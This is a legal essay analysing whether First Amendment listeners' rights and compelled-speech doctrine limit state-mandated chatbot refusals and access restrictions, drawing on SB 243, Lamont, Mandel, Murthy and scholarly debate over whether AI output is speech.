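# Do listeners' rights limit government-mandated refusals and access restrictions for AI systems?

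## The mandates and the basic rules of free speech law

Governments have begun to require that AI systems refuse certain requests, filter certain outputs, or stay closed to certain users. In the United States, such rules raise questions under the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Two First Amendment doctrines matter most here. The right to receive information, also called listeners' rights, protects the interest of readers, viewers and users in receiving speech, as distinct from a speaker's interest in expressing it. The compelled speech doctrine bars government from making a private party express, carry or fund a message it would not choose. Courts have only begun to consider how far these doctrines limit what a government may make an AI system refuse.

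Suppose an adult in California is writing a novel and asks a companion chatbot (a program that gives human-like replies and can keep up a relationship over many conversations) to draft the diary of a character who is thinking about suicide. Both the request and the diary are lawful, but the chatbot declines and shows a crisis line number because its operator is complying with SB 243, a 2025 California statute. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the statute, which forbids an operator to let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The duty covers adults as well as children and has no exception for fiction, research or news. The statute leaves the protocol's design to the operator, so a company could perhaps comply and still help the novelist. But anyone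 injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, while the company loses very little by refusing the novelist.

### Five kinds of mandate

SB 243 creates a mandated refusal, which is a legal duty on a developer or operator to make an AI system decline certain requests or avoid producing certain outputs. An access restriction is a legal rule that limits a system, or some of its functions, to people who meet a condition such as age, identity or licence. The mandates can be divided further into five kinds.

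1. A ban on an output. Minnesota can fine technology companies that enable users to create nude images of real people, and a federal judge has let the state enforce that law while a suit by the AI company xAI proceeds, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported.
2. A filtering duty. SB 243's protocol against self-harm content is one.
3. A limit on who may use a system. From January 2027 the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) will bar operators from providing an AI companion to anyone they know or have reason to believe is under eighteen, unless they have safeguards against a long list of behaviours, among them romantic interaction and excessive praise.
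4. A condition on release. New York's RAISE Act comes nearest among enacted laws: from January 2027 it will require developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans and register with a new state office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), though it stops short of making them wait for approval.
5. A required statement. Where a reasonable person would take the companion for a human being, Connecticut will make the operator disclose that it is an AI, either in a notice that stays on the screen or in one that recurs every three hours, and every hour for minors.

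Most statutes combine several of these mandates. At least eleven states had companion chatbot laws by June 2026, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that all of them require both a crisis protocol and a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. A court has to review each requirement in such a law separately, since it might strike down a filter but uphold the reminder.

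These kinds of mandate also overlap in practice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads Connecticut's definition of a companion as broad enough to cover every general-purpose consumer chatbot. Because guardrails that reliably prevent a language model from producing particular outputs are hard to build, the firm thinks the law may work as a ban on chatbots for under-18s. On that reading, a duty to filter becomes an access restriction when filtering is too difficult or too risky to attempt.

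### How a refusal comes about

Developers have three main places to put a refusal, and each blocks different speech.

One is the model itself, which a developer trains further on examples of requests it should decline, rewarding it for declining them. This training changes the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The weights contain no list of forbidden questions. The model generalises from its examples, so the line between what it refuses and what it answers is uneven. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, gives an example from April 2023, when ChatGPT refused to write an advertisement falsely claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer but on the same day wrote one making that claim for aspirin. Models have improved a great deal since then, but refusals still depend on resemblance,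 so a model may refuse a lawful request that looks like a forbidden one.

Developers can also remove material earlier, from the training data. Chinese companies do this to satisfy their government's audits, "weeding out problematic information from training data", according to the Financial Times, as quoted by the lawyer Paradis (2024) in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. A model trained without the material gives a thin or wrong answer instead of refusing, so the user has no sign that anything is missing.

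Restrictions can also be built into a classifier, a separate program that scores text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. It can run on the user's message before the model answers, or on the model's answer before the user gets it. The Connecticut act effectively calls for both, because operators must detect messages "clearly indicating a risk" of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and must also prevent output that encourages those things. If an operator blocks the input, the novelist loses every possible answer, including a careful one. If it blocks only the output, the question still reaches the model and the novelist loses a particular draft, though one bad paragraph can cause a long and otherwise harmless reply to be blocked. The crudest version is a keyword list. Paradis mentions that Chinese developers keep databases of sensitive terms, including "Winnie the Pooh".

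Finally, a mandate can restrict access to the account itself. The check comes before any conversation, so someone who fails it loses everything the system could have produced on any subject. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that when Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, Ash, an app its maker advertised as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped people in the state from setting up a profile and showed them a pop-up about the state's policy. Access can also depend on what the user types. The free-speech group FIRE objects to a New York bill, S 5668, that would shut some companion bots down for 24 hours whenever they detect expressions of potential self-harm. A single false alarm from a classifier would then lock the user out for a day.

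Legislatures mostly prescribe a result and leave the method to the company. This is sensible engineering policy, but it makes the amount of lawful speech a statute removes depend on how the company chooses to comply.

### When the First Amendment applies

The First Amendment restrains only federal and state government. If a company decides on its own that its model will not write about suicide, a novelist can complain or switch products but has no constitutional claim. The company may have one if the state tries to reverse its decision. In *AI And Free Speech*, law professors Volokh and Bambauer discuss companies that tilt their models' output toward an ideology. Volokh thinks this may be both bad customer relations and protected expression.

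A First Amendment claim therefore depends on where the refusal came from, which the user often cannot tell from the screen. The claim requires a link to government, which lawyers call "state action." A statute easily meets this requirement, and so does a court judgment in a private lawsuit, because the Supreme Court held in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) that a state court acts as the state when it applies libel law. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, could therefore argue that the First Amendment barred all the private tort claims against it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes that motion.

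Informal government pressure is harder to judge than a formal mandate. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court treated this as state censorship. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the justices unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies. A plaintiff must also connect the pressure to the particular loss. The social media users in Murthy v. Missouri (2024) failed to do so because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content, and the users could not show that federal officials caused the removals they complained of.

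AI companies now face considerable pressure of this kind. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. An injunction would clearly be state action. If OpenAI had quietly closed the accounts of seventeen-year-olds while the suit was pending, any of them who sued would face the Murthy problem. I would not be surprised if most real disputes about chatbot refusals started from similarly unclear facts.

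### Content, scrutiny and unprotected speech

Once government is responsible for a restriction, courts ask whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject, message or viewpoint. A content-neutral law does not depend on any of these, such as a rule that closed every chatbot at midnight. Among content-based laws, courts are most hostile to those that favor one viewpoint over another. Sunstein gives the example of draft Chinese rules from 2023 that would have forbidden companies to make negative statements about the nation's leaders. He argues that the prohibition on viewpoint discrimination also applies to restrictions on AI, largely because of the people who want to read the output.

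The statutes on self-harm show how hard it can be to tell a rule based on subject from one based on viewpoint. California's statute applies to a subject, so it covers the novelist's diary. Connecticut's would probably allow the diary, because it applies to output that encourages suicide, self-harm or physical violence. But a rule that permits text against suicide and forbids text in favour of it looks more like a viewpoint rule than California's does. Connecticut's statute may therefore receive the worse classification even though it restricts less speech.

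The label matters because it normally fixes the level of scrutiny, meaning how much the government has to prove.

| Level | What the law must satisfy | Where courts normally use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Narrow tailoring to a compelling government interest, normally by the least restrictive means | Content-based laws |
| Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | Content-neutral laws, and laws on conduct that burden speech incidentally |
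| Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest | Ordinary economic regulation that does not burden speech |

Narrow tailoring is the required fit between the speech a law burdens and the harm the law is meant to prevent. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, though Paradis points out that they have sometimes won in national security cases. For expressive conduct, courts apply a form of intermediate scrutiny named after United States v. O'Brien (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card.

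Some speech gets no protection. Sunstein's list includes bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation, false commercial advertising, copyright infringement, libel within constitutional limits, and child pornography. His main point about AI, which I think is right, is that speech in these categories is just as unprotected when a machine produces it. A law requiring developers to keep their systems from disseminating it might therefore raise no constitutional problem.

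Requiring AI companies to block only unprotected speech raises complications, some of which Sunstein notes himself. A statute that merely required them to block "unprotected speech" might be too vague to enforce, because the boundaries of the categories are so intricate. The categories can also be narrower than they sound. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Court protected virtual child pornography, which is made without any real child, a decision Sunstein considers vulnerable. He also notes that if someone has ChatGPT write a libel about a neighbour and never shows it to anyone, nobody has been libelled. Libel depends on publication and on the publisher's state of mind, and a filter has to act before either is settled, so it will inevitably stop some drafts that would never have become unlawful.

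### Facial and as-applied challenges

A plaintiff can bring a facial challenge, which seeks to strike down a law in all its applications, or an as-applied challenge, which seeks only to stop the government from applying the law to a particular party or activity. Technology companies prefer facial challenges because one victory strikes down the whole statute.

Moody v. NetChoice (2024) made that victory harder to win. Trade groups had brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back, and America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) says the justices chastised the plaintiffs for the breadth of their challenge. Under Moody, a court must first determine all the activities and actors the law covers. It must then decide which of those applications violate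 the First Amendment, and it can strike down the law on its face only if they substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The parties had argued mostly about Facebook's news feed and YouTube's homepage, and nobody had examined how the laws would affect direct messages or a payment service like Venmo.

Someone bringing a facial challenge to SB 243 would have to weigh the novelist's lost diary against the cases in which the protocol stops a chatbot from urging a distressed user toward self-harm, which most judges would presumably allow a state to prevent. The challenger would also need evidence of how often each occurs across many products with different filters. The novelist's as-applied claim needs far less evidence. The statute also has a severability clause that lets a court invalidate one application and keep the others, so California could lose to the novelist and still enforce the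 law against nearly everyone else.

A court that took the novelist's case, or the chatbot company's, would have to answer these questions in roughly this order:

1. Did the government cause the refusal, or did the company choose it?
2. Is there a right to receive the speech at issue, and if the company is the one suing, may it assert its users' right (lawyers call this third-party standing)?
3. Does that right extend to the output of an AI system? Sunstein calls this unanswered, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) opens with a judge who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech".
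4. Does an order to refuse, or to display a notice, compel the company to speak?
5. If the speech falls outside the unprotected categories, is the law content-based or content-neutral, and which level of scrutiny follows?
6. Is the law narrowly tailored, given how refusals and filters actually behave?
7. If it fails, does it fail as a whole or only as applied to this plaintiff?

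## The right to receive information and its limits

The First Amendment protects speech and the press but does not mention hearing or reading. The Supreme Court developed the right to receive information case by case, in disputes over leaflets, mail, films and drug prices. Most of these cases also involved a speaker with its own First Amendment rights. A chatbot may have no such rights. The most relevant cases for the California novelist, whose companion chatbot would not draft a diary, are therefore the few in which a listener won without a speaker who had rights.

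### Leaflets, mail and films

Struthers, Ohio, an industrial town where many people worked nights and slept by day, made it an offence to knock or ring a doorbell to hand out leaflets. Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, was fined ten dollars for going door to door with invitations to a religious meeting. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction in Martin v. City of Struthers (1943), reasoning that freedom of speech covers the right to distribute literature and "necessarily protects the right to receive it". The town had decided for every household that such callers were unwelcome, when it could have punished only those who ignored a householder's wishes. But Martin was herself speaking, so the householders' right only strengthened a claim she already had. In Thomas v. Collins (1945), the Court similarly found that Texas's requirement that union organisers register before recruiting burdened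 both the organiser's right to speak and the workers' right to hear him.

In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the plaintiffs were listeners, and no speaker joined them. A 1962 federal statute required the Post Office to detain "communist political propaganda" from abroad. Customs officers examined unsealed mail from certain countries at ten or eleven screening points. If they classed an item as propaganda, the Post Office sent the addressee a card. Anyone who failed to return the card within twenty days lost the item, and the Post Office assumed they wanted nothing similar in future. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued over a detained copy of the Peking Review. The Post Office took the lawsuit as proof that he wanted such mail and promised to stop detaining it.

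The Supreme Court struck the statute down without dissent, on the narrow ground that the government may not make people ask in writing for their mail. The Court reasoned that a schoolteacher without tenure, for example, might not dare to request something that federal officials had condemned. Justice Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the addressees would have had a harder case if they had relied on the rights of foreign governments, but they were claiming a right of their own. Without that right, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* calls Lamont the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights independent of any speaker's.

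Lamont, the novelist's best precedent, establishes that a reader can win when the sender may have no constitutional rights. But the Peking Review had human authors, even if they were abroad and working for a hostile state, so Lamont does not settle whether a reader can win when nobody wrote the text. The judge in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025) faced that harder question.

Stanley v. Georgia (1969) went further in one respect, because the speech itself was unprotected. Georgia convicted Robert Stanley of possessing obscene films that police found in his home. The Court reversed the conviction, even though the First Amendment gave no one a right to make or sell the films. It relied partly on the right to receive information and partly on the privacy of the home.

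Two years later, in United States v. Reidel (1971), the Court refused to infer that anyone had a right to sell Stanley his films. A state that cannot punish someone for keeping obscene material at home may therefore still prosecute anyone who supplies it. This limits Stanley's use against a mandated refusal, which applies to the supplier. If a legislature ordered AI companies not to generate obscene stories, a user could cite Stanley to defend keeping the stories already on his laptop, but the case would not entitle him to new ones.

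### Broadcasters, pharmacists and banks

The Supreme Court has also relied on listeners' rights to uphold government regulation. In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered the station to give him time to reply. The station argued that the order violated its freedom of speech. In Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC (1969) the Court upheld the order, holding that the rights of viewers and listeners outranked those of broadcasters.

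A state could try the same argument for AI, that users have a right to balanced or accurate information and so government may regulate the companies that provide it. But Red Lion depended on the scarcity of radio frequencies. The government had to choose who could broadcast, and so could attach conditions to the licence. The Court refused to extend this reasoning to newspapers in 1974, and chatbots do not compete for a limited number of frequencies either.

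Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council (Virginia Pharmacy, 1976) is closer to the novelist's position. Virginia treated it as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise the price of prescription drugs. Prices varied widely, and in one part of the state the same quantity of an antibiotic cost from $1.20 to $9.00. A patient who needed daily medication and two organisations whose members bought drugs sued successfully, with no pharmacist among the plaintiffs.

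The Court wrote, however, that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and that where one exists the First Amendment protects both the speaker and the listeners. Virginia had pharmacists who would have advertised if the law had let them. The listeners could sue alone, but their right still depended on a willing speaker.

Lower courts have required evidence that this condition is met. In Pennsylvania Family Institute v. Black (2007), an advocacy group sent judicial candidates a questionnaire about their views and blamed the state's rules of judicial conduct when candidates would not answer. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case because the group had not shown that any candidate would have answered without the rules. A chatbot user who sues over a mandated refusal has much the same problem, because the user would need to show that the chatbot would have answered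 without the mandate.

In Bellotti (1978), the Court considered listeners' interests in a case brought by speakers whose own rights were in doubt. Massachusetts had barred banks and business corporations from spending money to influence most referendums, including one on a graduated income tax. The state argued that corporations lacked the free speech rights of natural persons. The Court ruled, five to four, that the relevant question was whether the law restricted speech of a kind the First Amendment exists to protect. Speech about a tax referendum informs voters whether it comes from a bank or an individual.

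| Case | Who brought the free speech claim | Did the speaker have rights of its own? | What the listeners' interest did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martin (1943) | The leafleter | Yes | Supported her claim |
| Lamont (1965) | The addressees | Doubtful, and the Court did not decide | Decided the case |
| Stanley (1969) | The owner of the films | No, because the films were obscene | Decided the case, together with privacy at home |
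| Red Lion (1969) | The broadcasters | Yes | Justified the regulation |
| Virginia Pharmacy (1976) | The customers | Yes, once the Court protected price advertising | Decided the case, given a willing speaker |
| Bellotti (1978) | Banks and other companies | The Court declined to settle how far | Made the speech worth protecting whoever paid for it |

Of these, Lamont and Stanley are the only cases in which a listener won without a speaker whose rights the Court recognised. They are limited support for a doctrine that may have to cover all AI output. Bellotti offers a reason to extend them, because if the value of speech lies in what it does for the audience, the speaker's legal status should matter less.

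### When the government's interest wins

Listeners can lose a case even when the court recognizes their right to receive information. Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist, was invited to a conference at Stanford in 1969, and other American universities also invited him to speak. Immigration law excluded people who advocated communism unless the Attorney General waived the bar. The State Department recommended a waiver, but the Attorney General's office refused, saying Mandel had strayed from the stated purposes of his previous visit. Mandel gave one of his talks to New York by transatlantic telephone. Several professors who wanted to debate him in person then sued.

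In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), six Supreme Court justices agreed with the professors who had invited Mandel that their right to receive information was at stake. Mandel had no right to enter the country, but that did not settle the professors' claim. The government argued that they could read his books or phone him instead. The Court was unwilling to hold that these alternatives extinguished their interest, because live debate and questioning may have qualities that a book lacks.

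The Supreme Court still ruled against the professors, because Congress has almost complete power over the admission of foreigners and had passed part of that power to the executive. If the Attorney General gave a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for a refusal, the Court held, judges would neither look behind it nor weigh it against the audience's interest. The majority feared that judges would otherwise have to let in every excluded speaker with an American audience, or else rank speakers by the quality of their ideas and the size of the crowd. Justice Marshall, dissenting, said he did not understand where the Court's standard came from. It required almost no explanation from the government, even though refusals were very unusual. In 1971 the Attorney General granted 6,196 of the 6,210 waivers that other officials had recommended.

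The first half of Mandel should matter more than the second for most AI laws. California has no immigration power to invoke when it regulates a companion chatbot, so a court has no obvious reason to defer to it in the same way. The state would surely argue that the novelist could use a search engine, visit a library or write the diary herself. Under Mandel, she could reply that part of what she has lost is the ability to question a source and get a response, which a chatbot offers and a reference book does not. This is only a partial answer, because the Court added that alternatives might count once judges began to balance the interests.

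A federal ban on a foreign chatbot would be a closer case. The government would cite Mandel, and users would cite Lamont. A reply from a server abroad looks more like the mail in Lamont than the visiting professor in Mandel, which favours the users, but judges are often reluctant to second-guess national security claims.

In Bluman v. Federal Election Commission (2011), a three-judge federal court upheld a speech restriction based on who was speaking. Federal law bars foreign citizens, apart from permanent residents, from spending money to support or oppose candidates. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. Many New Yorkers would have accepted one. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in the court's opinion that the government has a compelling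 interest in keeping foreign citizens out of the process by which Americans govern themselves. The Supreme Court affirmed without writing an opinion.

Bluman is hard to reconcile with the broadest reading of Bellotti. A flyer informs a voter equally well no matter who pays for it, yet the court upheld the ban because the people paying were foreigners. A state defending an AI law may well argue that if the government can keep a Canadian lawyer's flyers from willing readers, it can do the same with a machine's output. But the decision covered only a narrow category of speech. It left foreigners free to speak about issues, as opposed to candidates, and nobody had sued as a reader. The decision would therefore help a state that wanted to stop AI systems from campaigning for candidates much more than one that wanted to stop them from discussing suicide.

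### Interference and supply

In all the cases that listeners won, the government had interfered with communication between two private parties. Courts have been much less sympathetic when listeners want the government itself to provide the speech.

The dispute began with school libraries. In Board of Education v. Pico (1982), students sued a New York State school board that had removed nine books, including Slaughterhouse-Five. Justice Brennan wrote that the removal could violate the students' right to receive ideas, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Blackmun agreed with much of the rest but declined to say that a state had any affirmative duty to provide students with ideas. Justice White cast the fifth vote to let the case go to trial and declined to discuss the First Amendment. The other four justices dissented, so the case settled almost nothing about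 the right to receive information.

The Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025) shows how limited the right to receive information has become in some places. A rural Texas county had removed 17 books from its public library, including *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*, a sex-education book for children and a history of the Ku Klux Klan. Officials called this routine weeding. A federal judge found that they had mainly wanted to prevent access to particular views, and ordered the books returned to the shelves. On appeal, ten of the 17 judges held that library patrons cannot use the right to receive information to challenge a removal, whatever the motive, and overruled the court's 1995 decision on school libraries.

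The Fifth Circuit reasoned mainly that the First Amendment forbids the government to stop you from receiving somebody else's book, but does not let you choose which books the government buys or keeps. The judges noted that a library also denies access to a book by never buying it, and nobody in the case thought patrons could sue over that. They also doubted that courts could find a workable standard for judging removals. A librarian who removes a racist book as inaccurate is often removing it because of its viewpoint, and the three-judge panel that first heard the appeal had split over nine of the 17 titles.

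The opinion's last and weaker reason is that removing a book does not stop anyone from receiving its contents, because patrons can buy it or borrow it elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with Mandel, where the Supreme Court declined to treat the availability of the same ideas by other routes as decisive. But the holding does not need this argument, because if there is no right to have the county supply a book, it does not matter whether patrons can get it elsewhere.

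Seven judges, short of a majority, also reasoned that a library's choice of books is the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Little v. Llano County*, 2025). That refusal does not endorse the Fifth Circuit's decision, which remains binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

Other courts have begun to follow it. Iowa ordered school libraries to remove books that describe or depict sex acts, and publishers, authors and a student's mother sued. In *Penguin Random House v. Robbins* (2026), the Eighth Circuit lifted an injunction against the law. It treated the student's right to receive books separately from the publishers' and authors' right to reach their readers. It found the student's claim likely to fail because she could get the books elsewhere and had no right to them at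 public expense. The publishers' claim was "not as straightforward", but the court found it likely to fail too, because a school library is part of the curriculum, and a state needs only a reasonable educational purpose to regulate the curriculum. A Florida trial judge went the other way, and the state's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Jensen's *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions* (2026).

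For AI, the distinction produces quite different results for the same refusal:

- If a county library put a chatbot on its website and told it not to discuss gender, patrons in Texas would probably have no claim. The county would be deciding what to supply.
- If Texas ordered every AI company to make its chatbot refuse the subject, the state would be blocking an exchange between private parties. Llano County gives it no help there, and the opinion accepts that the government cannot stop you from receiving a book that someone else is willing to give you.
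- If a company decided on its own not to discuss the subject, its users would have no constitutional claim at all.

The first two can be hard to tell apart when the government is paying. In 2003 the Supreme Court let Congress require internet filters in libraries that accept certain federal funds, and a state might similarly buy a filtered chatbot for its schools. The state would have a much weaker argument for using a school contract to dictate what the chatbot company's other customers may read.

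A law that stops people from producing speech for a willing audience interferes with that audience at least as much as one that stops delivery. Texas might object that there is nothing to block, because a chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, while the Peking Review was already in a post office. But the price advertisements in Virginia Pharmacy did not exist either, which suggests that this difference should not matter.

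The listener cases don't change the third result. No decision from Martin onwards ordered an unwilling private speaker to talk because a listener had a constitutional right to hear. Red Lion comes closest, but there an agency had imposed the duty and the Court only upheld it. Even the three dissenters in Murthy v. Missouri, who thought officials had unlawfully pressured Facebook, accepted that private entities such as newspapers may refuse to publish anything they choose. A user who wants a right to an answer has to find it in a contract or a statute, and the company would probably challenge such a statute as compelled speech.

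### Does an account holder have standing?

A listener who sues in federal court also needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably fix. The users in Murthy blamed federal officials for the removal of posts about COVID-19 and elections. They relied partly on a "right to listen", saying they had lost the chance to read what other people would have posted.

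In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court majority called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any social media user sue over the censorship of anyone in whose speech they claimed an interest. Courts recognize a listener's injury only if the listener has "a concrete, specific connection to the speaker". The professors who had invited Mandel had such a connection, and so did the patients who wanted to know drug prices in Virginia. The users in *Murthy* said they needed uncensored social media for their work as scientists, pundits and activists, but could not name a specific removal that had harmed them. The digital rights group EFF, which has long supported listeners' suits, reads the decision as narrowing the right.

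A chatbot's account holder should pass this test more easily than most listeners. The novelist asked for the diary rather than hoping one would turn up in her feed, and the reply would have gone only to her. She can produce the date, the wording of her request and the refusal. Her connection is closer than the one the Virginia patients had with any particular pharmacist, and the Supreme Court cited their case with approval. Their example should also help people who have no account because of an access restriction, provided they can say which system they would use and for what.

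The state can reasonably reply that the test requires a connection to a speaker. The novelist has a relationship with the company, but the company did not write the diary and may never have imagined it. If the chatbot is not a speaker either, there is no speaker. This seems a poor reason to dismiss her case before a court has considered whether the output is speech, although a judge who doubts that it is might find the argument attractive.

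Causation will probably be harder for her to show than connection. Companies have their own reasons to keep companion chatbots from discussing suicide, so she has to show that this one would have answered her without the statute. The best evidence would be an on-screen message giving the law as the reason for the refusal, like the one that Ash, the therapy app, showed people in Illinois. She might also show that the product answers the same request in other states, or that it answered hers before the law took effect. If the company complied by filtering its training data, she may never learn that she had grounds to sue.

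Even a successful lawsuit might not restore access to restricted speech. The plaintiffs in Murthy argued that Facebook was still applying policies it had adopted under government pressure. The Court accepted that this might be true but held that it did not help them, because the platforms would remain free to keep those policies after an injunction. Facebook was still restricting one plaintiff's posts about vaccines in the spring of 2023, around the time the president signed the resolution ending the COVID-19 national emergency.

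An AI company might behave in the same way. If it has already trained a model to refuse, undoing that training costs money, and its lawyers may prefer to keep the refusals. California's statute adds a difficulty because it lets injured people sue for damages. An injunction against state officials would not directly bind those people, though a ruling that the law is unconstitutional would give the company a strong defence against their suits.

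The simplest way to solve both problems is for the company to state under oath that it would answer if the law allowed. That would establish the willing speaker that Virginia Pharmacy presupposes and make it likely that an injunction would get the novelist an answer. Without such a statement, the novelist might do better in a state court, since states set their own standing rules and some are less strict than the federal rules.

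## Whether AI output is speech that users have a right to receive

Even if the chatbot company swears that it would have given the novelist the diary she asked for had California allowed it, she would still have to show that the diary is speech. The right to receive information is a right to receive speech, and a model rather than a person would have written the diary.

An AI model has no rights of its own. Sunstein compares AI to toasters and blankets in this respect. He found only one decision on the free speech rights of animals, a 1983 appeal about a business licence for Blackie the Talking Cat. The court noted that Blackie was not a person and that the Bill of Rights did not protect him. Any right to AI output must therefore belong to a human being, either the user or someone behind the company.

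### The listener's argument

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, start with the company. It chooses what a model learns from and corrects its answers, somewhat as a newspaper hires and edits reporters, so the output might count as the company's own speech. They are unsure about this. Staff never see most of what a model writes and could not have predicted much of it. A company also influences its speech whenever it hires or fires someone, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of that. But they think courts may never have to settle the company's rights, because users have rights of their own. The argument has four steps:

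1. The First Amendment protects "speech" and not just speakers. The Fourteenth Amendment protects the liberty of persons, which includes the liberty to hear.
2. The usual reasons for protecting speech apply to audiences too. Voters need to hear arguments in order to govern themselves, and people looking for the truth need rival ideas to compare.
3. Courts already protect some speech for the audience's sake when the source has doubtful rights or none, as with the foreign propaganda in Lamont. Courts periodically hold that the dead have no constitutional rights either, yet Americans surely have a protected interest in reading Aristotle and Machiavelli.
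4. Readers can gain at least as much from an AI program as from advertising or foreign propaganda. The First Amendment should therefore protect what they read, whether or not anyone at the company was expressing anything.

The third step is the weakest. Machiavelli and the editors of the Peking Review meant something by what they wrote, so their examples establish that a speaker can lack rights, but don't address the case where there is no speaker. Volokh and colleagues reply that the value to the listener is the same either way, and that free speech law protects a devil's advocate, who argues for something he does not believe. The comparison to a devil's advocate helps a little, although he still knows what he is arguing.

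Bluman also poses a challenge to the argument from listeners' rights. In that case, a court upheld a ban that kept a Canadian lawyer's campaign flyers from willing readers. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig cites it as proof that having an audience does not make all political speech protected. Volokh and colleagues answer that Bluman rests on special rules about foreigners' participation in American government and leaves Lamont intact.

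Sunstein reaches a similar view by starting from a law he thinks must be unconstitutional, one that forbids AI to say anything negative about the president. He calls it "an abhorrent conclusion" that the government could pass this law simply because machines have no rights, and he looks for a way to avoid it. He considers reading the First Amendment as a flat ban on viewpoint discrimination, whoever or whatever the law applies to, but rejects this because he thinks a law violates the First Amendment only if it violates somebody's rights. He also considers relying on the rights of the people behind the machine. That works for a filmmaker who uses AI to make images, but less well as systems become more autonomous. He writes that the government probably would not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights by silencing his monster.

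For the remaining argument, that people have a right to listen, Sunstein relies on Mandel, where the Court recognised the professors' interest in hearing their guest although the guest had no rights. He accepts that this reasoning has some odd consequences. For example, it would be unconstitutional to require a Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives answers such as "Most likely" when shaken, to answer favourably whenever someone asked about the president.

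### The user as author

Volokh and colleagues' second argument, that people use AI to create their own speech, fits the novelist's case better. People edit AI drafts, use AI to fill gaps in their writing, or ask it for research to use in an article.

Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public. Courts protect filming because the footage can be shown to other people later, even though the person filming is not speaking or directly helping anyone to listen. Like an AI system, a camera is not human, but its owner decides where to point it, much as a user decides what to ask. The First Amendment also names one such technology, "the press", which was originally a machine.

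Under this argument, the novelist does not have to show that the chatbot or the company was saying anything. She wanted a draft that she could cut, rewrite and publish in a novel, and the First Amendment clearly protects novels. The argument helps less if someone asks a chatbot about the French Revolution out of curiosity and writes nothing about it, so that person needs the listener's argument.

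Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, object that nobody has a right to the best tool. Firing a machine gun at a block of marble might produce a more impressive sculpture than a chisel would, but sculptors have no free speech right to machine guns. This is a good answer to the claim that every AI regulation violates users' rights. If a state limited data centres' electricity use, chatbots might get slower and worse, but their users would have a weak First Amendment claim.

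This argument is much weaker when applied to a mandated refusal. Machine gun laws have nothing to do with sculpture, whereas California's filter applies because of the words' subject. A closer comparison would be a law that let everyone own a word processor but made the software block passages about suicide. The Supreme Court has also protected speakers' tools. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by a few large newspapers, even though paper and ink are not speech.

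### Speech without a protected speaker

Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, is the best-known opponent of the view that AI outputs are protected speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, he worries about the fate of laws meant to stop AI from helping people make pandemic viruses or attack infrastructure. Such laws have to restrict what models output, and he argues that the most effective versions would be hard to defend in court if outputs were fully protected speech.

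His main premise is that speech gets full protection only when someone with First Amendment rights is communicating, and he goes through the candidates in turn:

- Developers build these systems to be able to say almost anything, including things the developers have never considered or would reject. If you ask a model for its favourite number, it has infinitely many possible answers, and nearly all of them would differ from its programmers' own favourites.
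- Users ask a model questions because they want something they had not already thought of. When you ask a friend a question, the friend's answer is not your speech.
- Corporations have speech rights only because the people in them do. If none of those people is speaking through the model, the corporation cannot be either.

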